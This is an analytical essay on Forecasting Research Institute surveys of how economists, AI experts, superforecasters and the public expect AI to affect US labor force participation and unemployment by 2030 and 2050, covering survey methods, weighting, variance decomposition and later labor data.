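# Forecasting Research Institute surveys on AI and US employment: what economists, AI experts and superforecasters expect for 2030 and 2050

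## Who was asked, and what they were asked to forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions from experts and skilled forecasters on subjects such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. It builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, according to its *About FRI* page. From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, FRI and academic co-authors surveyed economists, AI specialists, proven forecasters and ordinary Americans about how AI will affect the US economy by 2030 and 2050. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the work.

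The respondents expect labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, to fall, but they expect little change in unemployment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median economist expects participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% at the start of 2050. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median forecast for 2050 is 55.0%. The median economist expects unemployment of 5% in both years, or 6% with rapid AI progress. The participation forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters are within two percentage points of the economists' forecasts.

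Public predictions had ranged much more widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. At the other end, the economist Alexander Arnon projected that AI would add 1.5% to US output by 2035. Such predictions combine a forecast of AI's capabilities with a forecast of their economic effects. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate the two.

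### Participation, unemployment and employment

All three labor measures come from a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They cover all US civilians aged 16 or over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. There is no upper age limit, so an aging population lowers participation even if AI has no effect.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* defines the participation rate as the share of that population in the labor force, meaning people who have a job or are actively looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. The employment rate is the share of the adult population with a job, which equals the participation rate times one minus the unemployment rate. In January 2025 participation was 62.6% and unemployment was 4.0%, according to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2025), so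 the employment rate was about 60.1%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 60 have jobs, 3 are looking for one, and 37 are neither working nor looking for work because they are retired, studying, ill or caring for family. If five of the 60 workers lose their jobs, the effect on the statistics depends on what those five do next.

| | Have a job | Looking | Neither | Participation | Unemployment | Employment |
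|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 3 | 37 | 63% | 4.8% | 60% |
| Five lose their jobs and keep looking | 55 | 8 | 37 | 63% | 12.7% | 55% |
| Five lose their jobs and give up looking | 55 | 3 | 42 | 58% | 5.2% | 55% |

Five jobs are lost in both cases. If the five people keep looking for work, unemployment jumps and participation doesn't change. If they give up, participation falls by five points and unemployment rises only slightly, the rise coming entirely from the smaller labor force in its denominator. So we can't tell much about how many people will have work from a forecast of stable unemployment alone.

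A jobless person counts as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks, such as by contacting an employer or sending an application, or are waiting to be recalled from a temporary layoff. Reading job listings is not enough, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. But one hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to count as employed, so if AI cut people's hours without ending their jobs, none of the three rates would change.

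A fall in the participation rate also doesn't show why people left the labor force. A worker who retires early because their stocks have risen lowers the rate as much as one who gives up looking for a job after repeated rejections.

### The people who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The researchers then removed 26 who did not meet the entry criteria for their group. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, responded at a much higher rate, with 38 of the 54 contacted taking part. Among members of the public, 401 of 1,395 took part.

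| Group | Target | Completed | Kept | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 150 | 90 | 69 | $100 an hour |
| AI industry staff | 50 | 30 | 27 | $100 an hour |
| AI policy researchers | 50 | 27 | 25 | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | 50 | 38 | 38 | $60 an hour |
| General public | 500 | 401 | 401 | $30, later $40, in total |

The survey took about eight hours on average, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Respondents counted their own hours and were paid hourly rates for between five and ten of them. Karger and colleagues also promised prizes of $100 to $500 for the best written explanations. The prizes rewarded reasoning rather than accuracy, which can't be scored for the 2050 forecasts until that year.

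The researchers looked for three groups of economists. To find economists who study AI, they searched a database of economics papers for work on technological change that mentions AI, and ranked the authors by citations, adjusted for the age of each paper. They added speakers from conferences on AI and the economy, and staff of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. They found economists who study growth and technology in much the same way, but without using conference speakers. To reach well-known economists, they invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, all current and former members of the Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel (a standing poll of prominent academics), and 200 of the highest-ranked authors at US institutions.

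The effort to recruit well-known economists mostly failed. Only two of the 69 economists come from that group, while 43 study growth and technology and 24 study AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary post, which shares the paper's title, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls them "69 leading economists", which somewhat overstates their standing. Many are established researchers, as 58% have at least 1,000 citations and 37% have published in one of the field's top five journals. But the sample is younger and less cited than the pool it came from, and only 35% of it is from North America, although every question is about the US economy.

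Karger and colleagues drew the names of AI industry staff at random from companies that had trained the largest models or ranked highest on a public leaderboard, and from AI startups that had raised at least $500 million. The policy researchers came from 53 US think tanks, or AI programs within them. Karger and colleagues usually combine these two groups as "AI experts". They reached superforecasters through existing contacts. Superforecasters had to have finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or to have done very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Members of the public came from CloudResearch Connect, an online service that recruits people for studies.

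The participation forecasts come from fewer people than these totals suggest. The three scenarios cover every possibility, so a person's overall forecast should fall between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters who broke this rule to reconsider, and discarded answers that still broke it. They did not ask members of the public to reconsider. The main participation results use forecasts from 60 economists, 47 AI experts, 34 superforecasters and 226 members of the public, which excludes 175 of the 401 public respondents. This changed the medians only slightly. For example, the economists' forecast for 2050 moved from 58.8% to 58.3%.

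### How much the weighting matters

Because so few economists responded, those who did may differ from those who did not. Karger and colleagues corrected for two visible differences, experience and continent. Of the economists in the pool, 57% had more than 20 years of experience and 55% were from North America, compared with 26% and 35% of respondents. The researchers weighted the respondents so that the sample resembled the pool on both traits. The largest weight is about 13 times the smallest.

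The paper calls the effect of this weighting "minimal" in one place and, for participation, "moderate-to-large" in another. The second description fits better. For 2030, the weighting lowered the economists' median from 61.5% to 61.0%, and from 60.0% to 59.3% under rapid progress (59.1% on the paper's charts). For 2050, it lowered the median from 60.0% to 58.3%, and from 58.0% to 55.0% under rapid progress.

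Without weights, the economists' most striking forecast, a fall in participation from 62.6% to 55.0%, would have been a fall to 58.0%. Weighting adds three points to the fall because it gives more influence to the experienced and North American economists who answered, and they were gloomier about participation than the rest. The correction is reasonable because these respondents resemble the economists who are missing, but it relies heavily on a few people. Karger and colleagues did not weight by citations, publication record or membership of the well-known group, although the sample also differs from the pool in these respects. They point out that the shifts are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. That is true, but most readers will remember the medians.

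The researchers did not weight the other groups, so those results describe the people who took part, not AI experts or superforecasters in general.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The survey included three descriptions, each several paragraphs long, of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Some of the examples:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs, with human assistants, quickly improve solar cells or fusion parts | Automated researchers compress years of work into days, weeks or months |
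| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Does almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly all staff | No human does better; the same holds for paralegals and bookkeepers |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer, and the AI negotiates the book contract |
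| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Driving | No car drives itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

An AI capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a human professional's 2025 salary for the same amount of time, and the results are generally as dependable as a professional's.

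Under the survey's instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep a capable system out of the workplace. An economist who assumes rapid progress and still predicts a modest fall in participation may doubt that such AI would displace workers, or may think employers would be slow to adopt it, and the median forecast does not distinguish between these reasons.

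Respondents also gave a probability for each scenario. They imagined a panel of experts choosing, at the end of 2030, the scenario that best matched the world, and estimated the chance that each scenario would be the most common choice. Economists gave rapid progress 14% on average. Before answering, respondents saw the averages from an earlier expert survey (about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid), which may have pulled some answers toward those figures.

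### The form of the questions

For both participation and unemployment, respondents made one unconditional forecast, based on everything they believe, including how fast AI will improve. They also made three conditional forecasts, each assuming that one of the scenarios comes true. For every forecast they gave a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For the unconditional and rapid cases only, they added a 10th and a 90th percentile. Someone who enters 50% as the 10th percentile for participation sees a one-in-ten chance that it ends up below 50%. The outcome should fall between the two percentiles 80% of the time. Each respondent therefore gave eight numbers per year for each measure, or 16 for the two years.

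Respondents gave no such ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they never directly stated how unsure they were about those forecasts. Karger and colleagues also did not ask for the employment rate, so readers can only approximate an employment forecast by combining the median forecasts for participation and unemployment.

Respondents who thought that nobody would be working or looking for work were told to enter 0% for unemployment. A forecast of complete automation would therefore appear as zero unemployment, so fears of that kind would show up in the answers about labor force participation instead.

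Respondents forecast labor force participation for the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Under the rapid scenario, they therefore had to guess how advanced AI would be in January and predict participation almost a year before AI reached the level described, and before employers could have done much with it. The economists' median 2030 forecast under rapid progress is less than two percentage points below their unconditional median. The early date may partly explain why that gap is so small, so the gap is weak evidence of how they think such AI would eventually affect employment.

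A delay of under a year hardly matters for the 2050 forecasts, but the scenarios stop at 2030. Respondents could follow the instructions and still make different assumptions about the next 20 years, such as that AI levels off after a rapid start or that it keeps improving throughout.

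## Why respondents expect participation to fall, and where they disagree

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues had a language model list the main reasons given, then corrected the list by hand. A second model marked where each reason appeared so that the researchers could compare groups. For labor force participation, they report how common each reason was with words such as "many" and "some" rather than counts, so the ranking of reasons is approximate.

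### Reasons for lower participation

Economists gave most weight to two opposing forces: AI replaces workers, and those workers move into other occupations, some of them new. Many respondents expected replacement to come first and new jobs to make up for it later, especially if AI progress is slow or moderate. One economist expected a partial recovery even after rapid progress, as AI made jobs safer, better paid and less tiring.

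The median forecasts show no such recovery. The median economist's forecast is lower under moderate progress than under slow progress, by 0.8 points for 2030 and 2.2 points for 2050. The gap between rapid and slow progress also grows, from 2.2 points for 2030 to 4.2 points for 2050. If most economists expected new jobs to catch up, these gaps would shrink.

Many respondents also cited aging and immigration. Large cohorts are retiring, and some respondents expected fewer immigrants to replace them. Others thought older people and women would work more. One economist argued that robotaxis and better tools for remote work would bring parents and disabled people into jobs. A few respondents expected AI to extend lives so much that people could no longer afford to retire.

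Aging probably explains less of the decline than these answers suggest. The Congressional Budget Office, whose projections also account for aging, expects participation to average 62.1% from 2046 to 2050, close to today's rate. The median economist expects 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow.

Economists stressed discouraged workers more than the other groups did. They worried that people whose skills AI had made obsolete would stop looking for jobs. Some respondents described people leaving the labor force for a happier reason, because AI had made them so rich that they preferred leisure. We can't tell from the forecasts which reason respondents had in mind.

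One economist's answer suggests why participation could fall far while unemployment barely changes. This economist thought no US government could survive unemployment above 15–20%, so the government would separate income from work before unemployment rose that high. People without jobs would then have little reason to look for one. Under rapid progress, the same economist expected few people to have conventional jobs by 2050, and most of those jobs to be in fields where society chooses to keep humans, such as politics, medicine and parts of teaching.

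### Why the effects might come slowly

Economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and the economy to change much less. When explaining their growth forecasts, they most often attributed this gap to slow adoption. They compared AI to electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

Some published growth forecasts rely on the same history. The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and listed the assumptions behind 12. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the lag for electricity at about 30 years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expect productivity booms to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, once around half of businesses have adopted it.

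Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure output. Firms that adopt AI spend money on retraining staff and redesigning work, but one economist pointed out that national accounts do not record the result as an asset. Measured productivity therefore looks poor at first and improves later. Respondents also named physical limits, since power plants, data centers, chips and robots take years to build.

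The groups differed somewhat in emphasis. AI policy researchers wrote more than the other groups about a possible bubble in AI investment. Superforecasters and AI industry staff more often expected diminishing returns from AI.

Respondents also forecast adoption directly. Karger and colleagues use as their baseline an estimate that people used generative AI in 3.35% of work hours in 2024. The median economist expects 10.1% in 2030. Under rapid progress, in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer, the median forecast rises to 24.2%, which would still leave about three quarters of work hours without generative AI.

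These lags explain the 2030 forecasts much better than those for 2050. If we count 20 to 30 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the productivity gains should arrive between about 2042 and 2052, and the power plants would be built by then too. Economists who expect only modest changes in 2050 after rapid AI progress must have other reasons, such as new jobs, regulation or a preference for human doctors and teachers.

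The comparison with electrification could also be wrong. A commenter on the summary post by Karger and colleagues objected that autonomous robots remove the need for buildings, shift schedules and layers of management designed around people. The commenter gave no data but did identify a weakness in the argument. Lags are long when old firms have to reorganize, but could be shorter if new firms built around AI replace them.

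### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham holds that forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The most extreme forecasts on his list support this view. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. He assumes AI can affect 20% of tasks and firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year from a model in which AI can do every task within 20 years. Economists who agreed on everything except these assumptions would still produce very different forecasts.

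*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a May 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, starts from the same contrast. It gives three explanations for the range of forecasts, the first being disagreement about which jobs AI can automate.

The entries in the middle of Cunningham's list support him less. Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but read the research differently, and get 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Acemoglu's 23% is also partly a judgment about costs and adoption, so it doesn't belong clearly to either side of the dispute.

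Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Cunningham. They asked the same people about AI progress and its effects, and found that people who assume the same progress still disagree about the effects. When every economist assumes rapid progress, the middle half of their participation forecasts for 2050 ranges from 50% to 60%. Under slow progress, the range is narrower, from 57.1% to 60.6%.

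The researchers also split economists into two groups by how likely they thought rapid progress was. Those who gave it an above-median probability predicted slightly lower participation, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

### Splitting up the variance

To measure the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean). Their method treats a participation rate as the result of three random draws. The first draw is a scenario, chosen using the group's average probabilities. The second is a forecaster, weighted toward those who thought that scenario likely. The third is a participation rate from that forecaster's own probability distribution, which the researchers estimated from their median and 10th and 90th percentiles.

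Respondents gave no percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers merged the two. They then calculated each person's implied forecast for the merged scenario from that person's unconditional forecast, their forecast under rapid progress, and the probability they gave to rapid progress.

If Y is the participation rate, R is whether progress is rapid, and I is the forecaster, the variance splits like this:

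Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Here E means an average, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is each forecaster's uncertainty once they know the scenario. The middle term is how much forecasters' average predictions differ within the same scenario, which Karger and colleagues treat as disagreement about economic effects. The last term comes from the gap between the scenarios' averages. The researchers split it into each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and forecasters' disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities.

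The table shows what share of the variance in participation forecasts comes from each source.

| Group and year | Own uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about scenario probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Economists, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
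| Superforecasters, 2050 | 71.8% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| General public, 2050 | 57.8% | 40.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. In their disagreement about 2050, differences over what would happen in each scenario account for almost 200 times as much variance as differences over how likely each scenario is. AI experts disagree with each other even more than economists do about what would happen in each scenario.

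### Why the 0.2% is so small

The ratio of 200 to 1 is less decisive than it sounds, because it results mostly from the scenario averages being close together. Multiplying the spread in the probabilities by the gap between the averages, then squaring the result, gives roughly the variance that comes from disagreement about probabilities. Economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.1, and the averages are about 4 points apart, so this variance is about (0.1 × 4)² = 0.16. That is about 0.4% of the total variance of about 45. The published figure is slightly lower because the actual spread and gap are slightly smaller than these round numbers.

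Disagreement about AI progress would explain only a small share of the variance even if economists disagreed as much as possible. If half of them were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, the standard deviation of their probabilities would be 0.5. With a 4-point gap between the scenarios, this disagreement would contribute (0.5 × 4)² = 4, or about 9% of the current variance. With the actual standard deviation, the gap would have to be about 42 points for the two kinds of disagreement to contribute equally.

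The method can give the opposite answer when forecasters expect very different outcomes across scenarios. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters who expect economic growth of 6–8% under rapid progress and 2–2.4% otherwise, and who put the probability of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Their disagreement about probabilities accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement within scenarios accounts for 3%.

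Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, with the middle half of them putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. The 0.2% means that this disagreement hardly affects their participation forecasts, because on average they expect rapid AI to lower participation by only a few percentage points. That supports Karger and colleagues, but it is mostly the same evidence as the conditional forecasts.

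### What counts as disagreement about the economy

A bigger problem is that "disagreement within scenarios" includes more than disagreement about what capable AI does to the economy.

The scenarios stop at 2030, so two people can assume the same scenario but give very different forecasts for 2050 because they disagree about AI progress after 2030. The method would count this as disagreement about economic effects. For example, one superforecaster's median forecast for the participation rate in 2050 was zero, because they expected AI to have displaced humans from the workforce by then. They cited several estimates of when such AI will arrive, so much of their difference from other respondents is about AI progress, which is consistent with Cunningham's view.

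The 2030 forecasts mostly avoid this problem, and in them disagreement within scenarios still far exceeds disagreement about probabilities (11.6% versus 0.2%). But they are a weak test because they are for the start of 2030, before AI reaches the level described.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the result harder to interpret. Of the 39.7% for economists in 2050, 32.2 points come from the merged case and 7.4 from rapid progress. The merged case contributes more because economists consider it much more likely. Relative to its probability, the rapid case contributes about 40% more disagreement than the merged case. Still, about four fifths of the 39.7% concerns futures without rapid progress, where economists may differ about aging, immigration or recessions as much as about AI. Karger and colleagues go too far when they attribute the disagreement primarily to the effects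 of "highly capable AI systems".

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides disagreement about which is more likely, but this probably matters little. The median forecasts for 2050 under those two scenarios are 2.2 points apart, and economists' probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. By the same arithmetic as before, this disagreement adds about 1% of the variance.

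Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines research, coding, robotics and other abilities, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may imagine different capabilities. The researchers conclude that this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

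This reply is only partly convincing. If some respondents assumed weaker robots than the text described and others followed the text, they disagreed about AI, and that disagreement matters for every job that involves physical work. The reply also doesn't address the researchers' concern that one person may imagine AI just past the threshold for rapid progress while another imagines AI far beyond it.

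Some answers did not fit the method. If someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and their forecast for that case has a standard deviation of 8 points, their unconditional forecast must have a standard deviation of at least 4.4 points. If they entered a narrower range, no forecast for the merged case is consistent with both answers. For participation in 2050, the researchers dropped 8% of economists' answers for this reason, 24% of AI experts' and 42% of the public's. (They write that 11–21% of economists' answers failed, depending on the question, but their table shows 6–16%.) People who think rapid progress likely are more likely to fail this test, so dropping these answers may understate disagreement about AI, especially among AI experts.

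Cunningham's claim still doesn't describe these economists well, because their forecasts of participation differ by ten points or more even when they are told to assume the same AI progress to 2030. His claim holds up better for the most extreme published models, which are based on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations for AI.

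### Did the survey pull answers toward the past?

Respondents saw historical data for each measure as they entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept the forecasts too close to the past, which could help explain why they are more moderate than some from the AI industry.

The participation forecasts look much like a continuation of the past trend. One superforecaster described extending the decline from 67.3% around 2000 to 62.6% in 2024, about 0.2 points a year, and then adding an effect for AI. Without the AI effect, that trend gives 61.6% in 2030 and 57.6% in 2050. The median economist's unconditional forecasts are 61.0% and 58.3%.

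This doesn't prove that the charts influenced anyone. Past trends are often a good guide, and respondents in every group could have looked up the same figures. Superforecasters were the only group whose most common reason for their growth and productivity forecasts was the historical record, and many of them would have used it even without a chart.

Seeing the earlier panel's averages may also have influenced the scenario probabilities. Economists gave moderate progress an average of 47%, close to the panel's 48%, but gave rapid progress 14%, well below the panel's 22%, so they did not simply copy the figures. If the averages did pull economists' answers toward the panel's, economists would have given rapid progress less than 14% without seeing them.

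Anchoring of this kind would also make economists seem to agree more about AI progress than they do. It could not overturn the variance result, because even the widest possible disagreement about rapid progress would explain only about 9% of the variance. Anchoring to the historical charts could matter more, because it may have led respondents to expect a smaller effect from rapid AI progress. Showing the charts to a random half of respondents would have made it possible to measure that influence.

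## Checks against a second panel and against data since the survey

In February 2026 FRI put a shorter version of the same questions to another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which helps show how much the results depend on who answers. LEAP respondents think rapid AI progress is more likely than the original respondents do, but their forecasts for labor force participation are similar. Since then, participation has fallen slightly faster than the median economist expected, and unemployment is the same as in January 2025.

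### Who is on LEAP

LEAP is a three-year project in which FRI surveys the same people every month to track how their views change. The panel includes experts (computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers), superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's early results.

Karger and colleagues report that of the 68 economists who completed the first three waves, 54 are professors and 30 work at one of the 50 top-ranked economics institutions. The economists' median citation count is 2,200. Of the 76 industry respondents who completed them, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 21 more work for other leading AI companies or helped build top models. FRI found most of the rest through publications and referrals. In February 2026, 231 experts,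 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public answered the questions about AI and the economy.

Other waves have covered different subjects. One included questions about hiring at technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the eighth wave, FRI repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

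LEAP experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. This is more than a fourfold rise, compared with the threefold rise expected by the median economist in the economic effects survey. Some of the gap is probably because most LEAP experts are not economists.

### Similar medians, with one exception

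The table shows median forecasts from both surveys. In each cell, the first figure comes from the economic effects survey and the second from LEAP.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% / 20% | 58.3% / 60.0% | 55.0% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% / 23% | 59.7% / 59.0% | 54.0% / 52.0% |
| Computer scientists | – / 15% | – / 59.3% | – / 50.0% |
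| Superforecasters | 10% / 15% | 58.2% / 60.0% | 54.6% / 55.8% |
| General public | 19% / 20% | 60.0% / 60.5% | 58.0% / 60.0% |

For 2030, the unconditional medians of each group differ by at most half a point between the surveys.

This agreement makes it less likely that the main results are an accident of recruitment, which was a real worry given the 3% completion rate among experts. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right. FRI ran both surveys, several people worked on both, and the questions were largely the same, so any bias from the scenarios or wording would probably affect both.

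LEAP's economists have a higher unconditional forecast for participation in 2050, even though they think rapid progress is twice as likely and everyone expects rapid progress to lower participation. The difference in scenario probabilities has little effect on the forecast. If rapid progress lowers participation by about 4 points, raising its probability from 10% to 20% should lower the forecast by only 0.4 points. Small differences in what people expect under slow or moderate progress can easily outweigh that.

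Weighting explains more of the difference. Without the weights that Karger and colleagues applied to their economists, the unconditional median for 2050 is 60.0%, the same as LEAP's, but the median under rapid progress is 58.0%, three points above LEAP's. The surveys match on the unconditional forecast without the weights and on the rapid-progress forecast with them, so I wouldn't read much into both groups having a rapid-progress median of exactly 55.0%.

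Computer scientists, whom only LEAP includes, are the exception. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 after rapid progress is 50.0%, with the middle half of forecasts between 30% and 57%. Their median 10th percentile is 40.9%, meaning the typical computer scientist sees a one-in-ten chance that participation will be lower than that. Yet they give rapid progress a 15% chance, compared with 20% among LEAP's economists. They differ from economists mainly in how much they expect such AI to change work, which fits Karger and colleagues' view of the disagreement better than Cunningham's. Some of them may be imagining much stronger AI after 2030, but that can't explain their forecast for 2030 itself, which is also the lowest of any group, at 57.4% after rapid progress.

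### Timing, sample or wording?

Karger and colleagues suggest that LEAP respondents could have given rapid progress higher probabilities because they were a different mix of people or because they answered later. LEAP respondents answered between February 9 and March 2, 2026, while many people had answered the economic effects survey months earlier. AI coding ability jumped in between. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares two Anthropic models released 2.5 months apart. The older one had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about five hours, and the newer one had the same rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours.

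LEAP's experts already gave rapid progress an average of 22% in June 2025, before the economic effects survey began, so timing probably isn't the main reason for the gap. If news over the winter had caused it, their earlier figure should have been lower.

The wording of the question may matter too. In June 2025, FRI asked LEAP respondents what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. In the economic effects survey, it asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most popular choice. The two answers can differ widely. Someone who expects the panelists to split 25% slow, 55% moderate and 20% rapid would answer 20% for "rapid" on the first question, but might answer only 5% on the second. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI at first reported the June answers as probabilities and corrected its report after a reader objected.

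Karger and colleagues describe the February answers as probabilities, and FRI may have changed the question by then. But those answers are bunched together, as expected shares would be. The middle half of LEAP's superforecasters gave slow progress between 15% and 34%, compared with 30% to 66% in the economic effects survey.

### Participation and unemployment since the survey

Labor force participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025, the survey's starting point, to 61.8% in November 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in both months. The November figures are from Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

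Labor force participation has already fallen by 0.8 points, half the decline the median economist expects by January 2030. If it were falling steadily toward the forecast of 61.0%, it would now be at 62.0%. At the recent pace, it would reach about 60.4% in January 2030, between the economists' unconditional forecast and their forecast of 59.3% under rapid AI progress.

The employment rate fell from about 60.1% to 59.3% (the second figure is from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report*, 2026). In a survey population of roughly 280 million adults, that is about two million fewer people in work than if the rate had held steady. The unemployment rate does not reflect this decline, and in November it even fell by 0.1 points because people left the labor force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The labor force shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million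 over the year.

Respondents forecast this pattern, but AI may not be the cause. Older people keep retiring, and the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that net immigration is close to zero. Immigrants are mostly of working age, so when fewer arrive, retirees make up a larger share of the population. Baker thinks that under these conditions, the last three months' average job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

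Economists also disagree about whether workers or jobs are in short supply. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong", since most people who want a job have one and the labor force is shrinking. He attributes that month's fall of 6,000 in payrolls to a lack of available workers. But Rainey also reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. If employers were competing hard for workers, we would expect wages to at least keep up with prices.

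We can't tell from twenty-two months of data which AI scenario we are in. The economists' forecasts of participation in 2030 are only 2.2 points apart under slow and rapid progress, and a recession or a change in immigration policy could move participation by a large part of that. Unemployment of 4.0% also doesn't refute Amodei's warning of 10–20%, because the rise he warned of could come as late as about 2030.

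Karger and colleagues also asked for short-term forecasts, including unemployment in March 2026 and economic growth over the year to the end of 2026. These can show how well respondents read the current economy, but they are a poor test of forecasts about AI and jobs because ordinary business conditions matter more than AI over a few months.

### Studies of AI's effect on employment

Researchers can learn more by comparing jobs that AI could affect heavily with jobs that it could not. In February 2026 Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published such a comparison, *AI is Simultaneously Aiding and Replacing Workers, Wage Data Suggest*. As Karger and colleagues summarize it, employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages in those sectors have not fallen. If AI were only replacing workers, lower demand for them should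 also push down wages. Judging by the title, Davis's explanation is that AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive.

Young workers may be faring worst. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark, revised in March 2026, found a similar decline among young workers. But the decline was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. The Danish result weakens the case that AI caused the US decline, but doesn't rule it out.

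Even if AI caused the whole 13% decline, it would barely change the national labor force participation rate, because few adults are both that young and in those occupations. The effect would show sooner in youth unemployment, which the median economist expects to rise from 7.9% in 2025 to 9.4% in 2030. Economists' forecasts of which occupations will grow by 2030 are almost unrelated to how exposed those occupations are to AI.

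### How close AI is to the scenarios

Coding is the easiest part of the scenarios to check because the scenarios specify how long the freelance coding jobs take. Under slow progress, AI does about half of the eight-hour jobs. Under moderate progress, it does almost all jobs of up to five days (about 40 working hours).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something similar. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. When Karger and colleagues wrote their survey, the best published figure was 2 hours 17 minutes, though on an easier set of tasks.

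If METR's tasks resembled freelance jobs, AI would already be well past the slow scenario in coding, four years early. It would still fall short of the moderate scenario, which requires completing almost all 40-hour tasks, because it completes only half of the 27-hour ones. If a model needs a time horizon ten times the length of a task to complete it almost every time, it would need a horizon of 400 hours, which is 14 months away at the current pace. If it needs a hundred times the length, reaching that horizon would take about 26 months, still well before the end of 2030.

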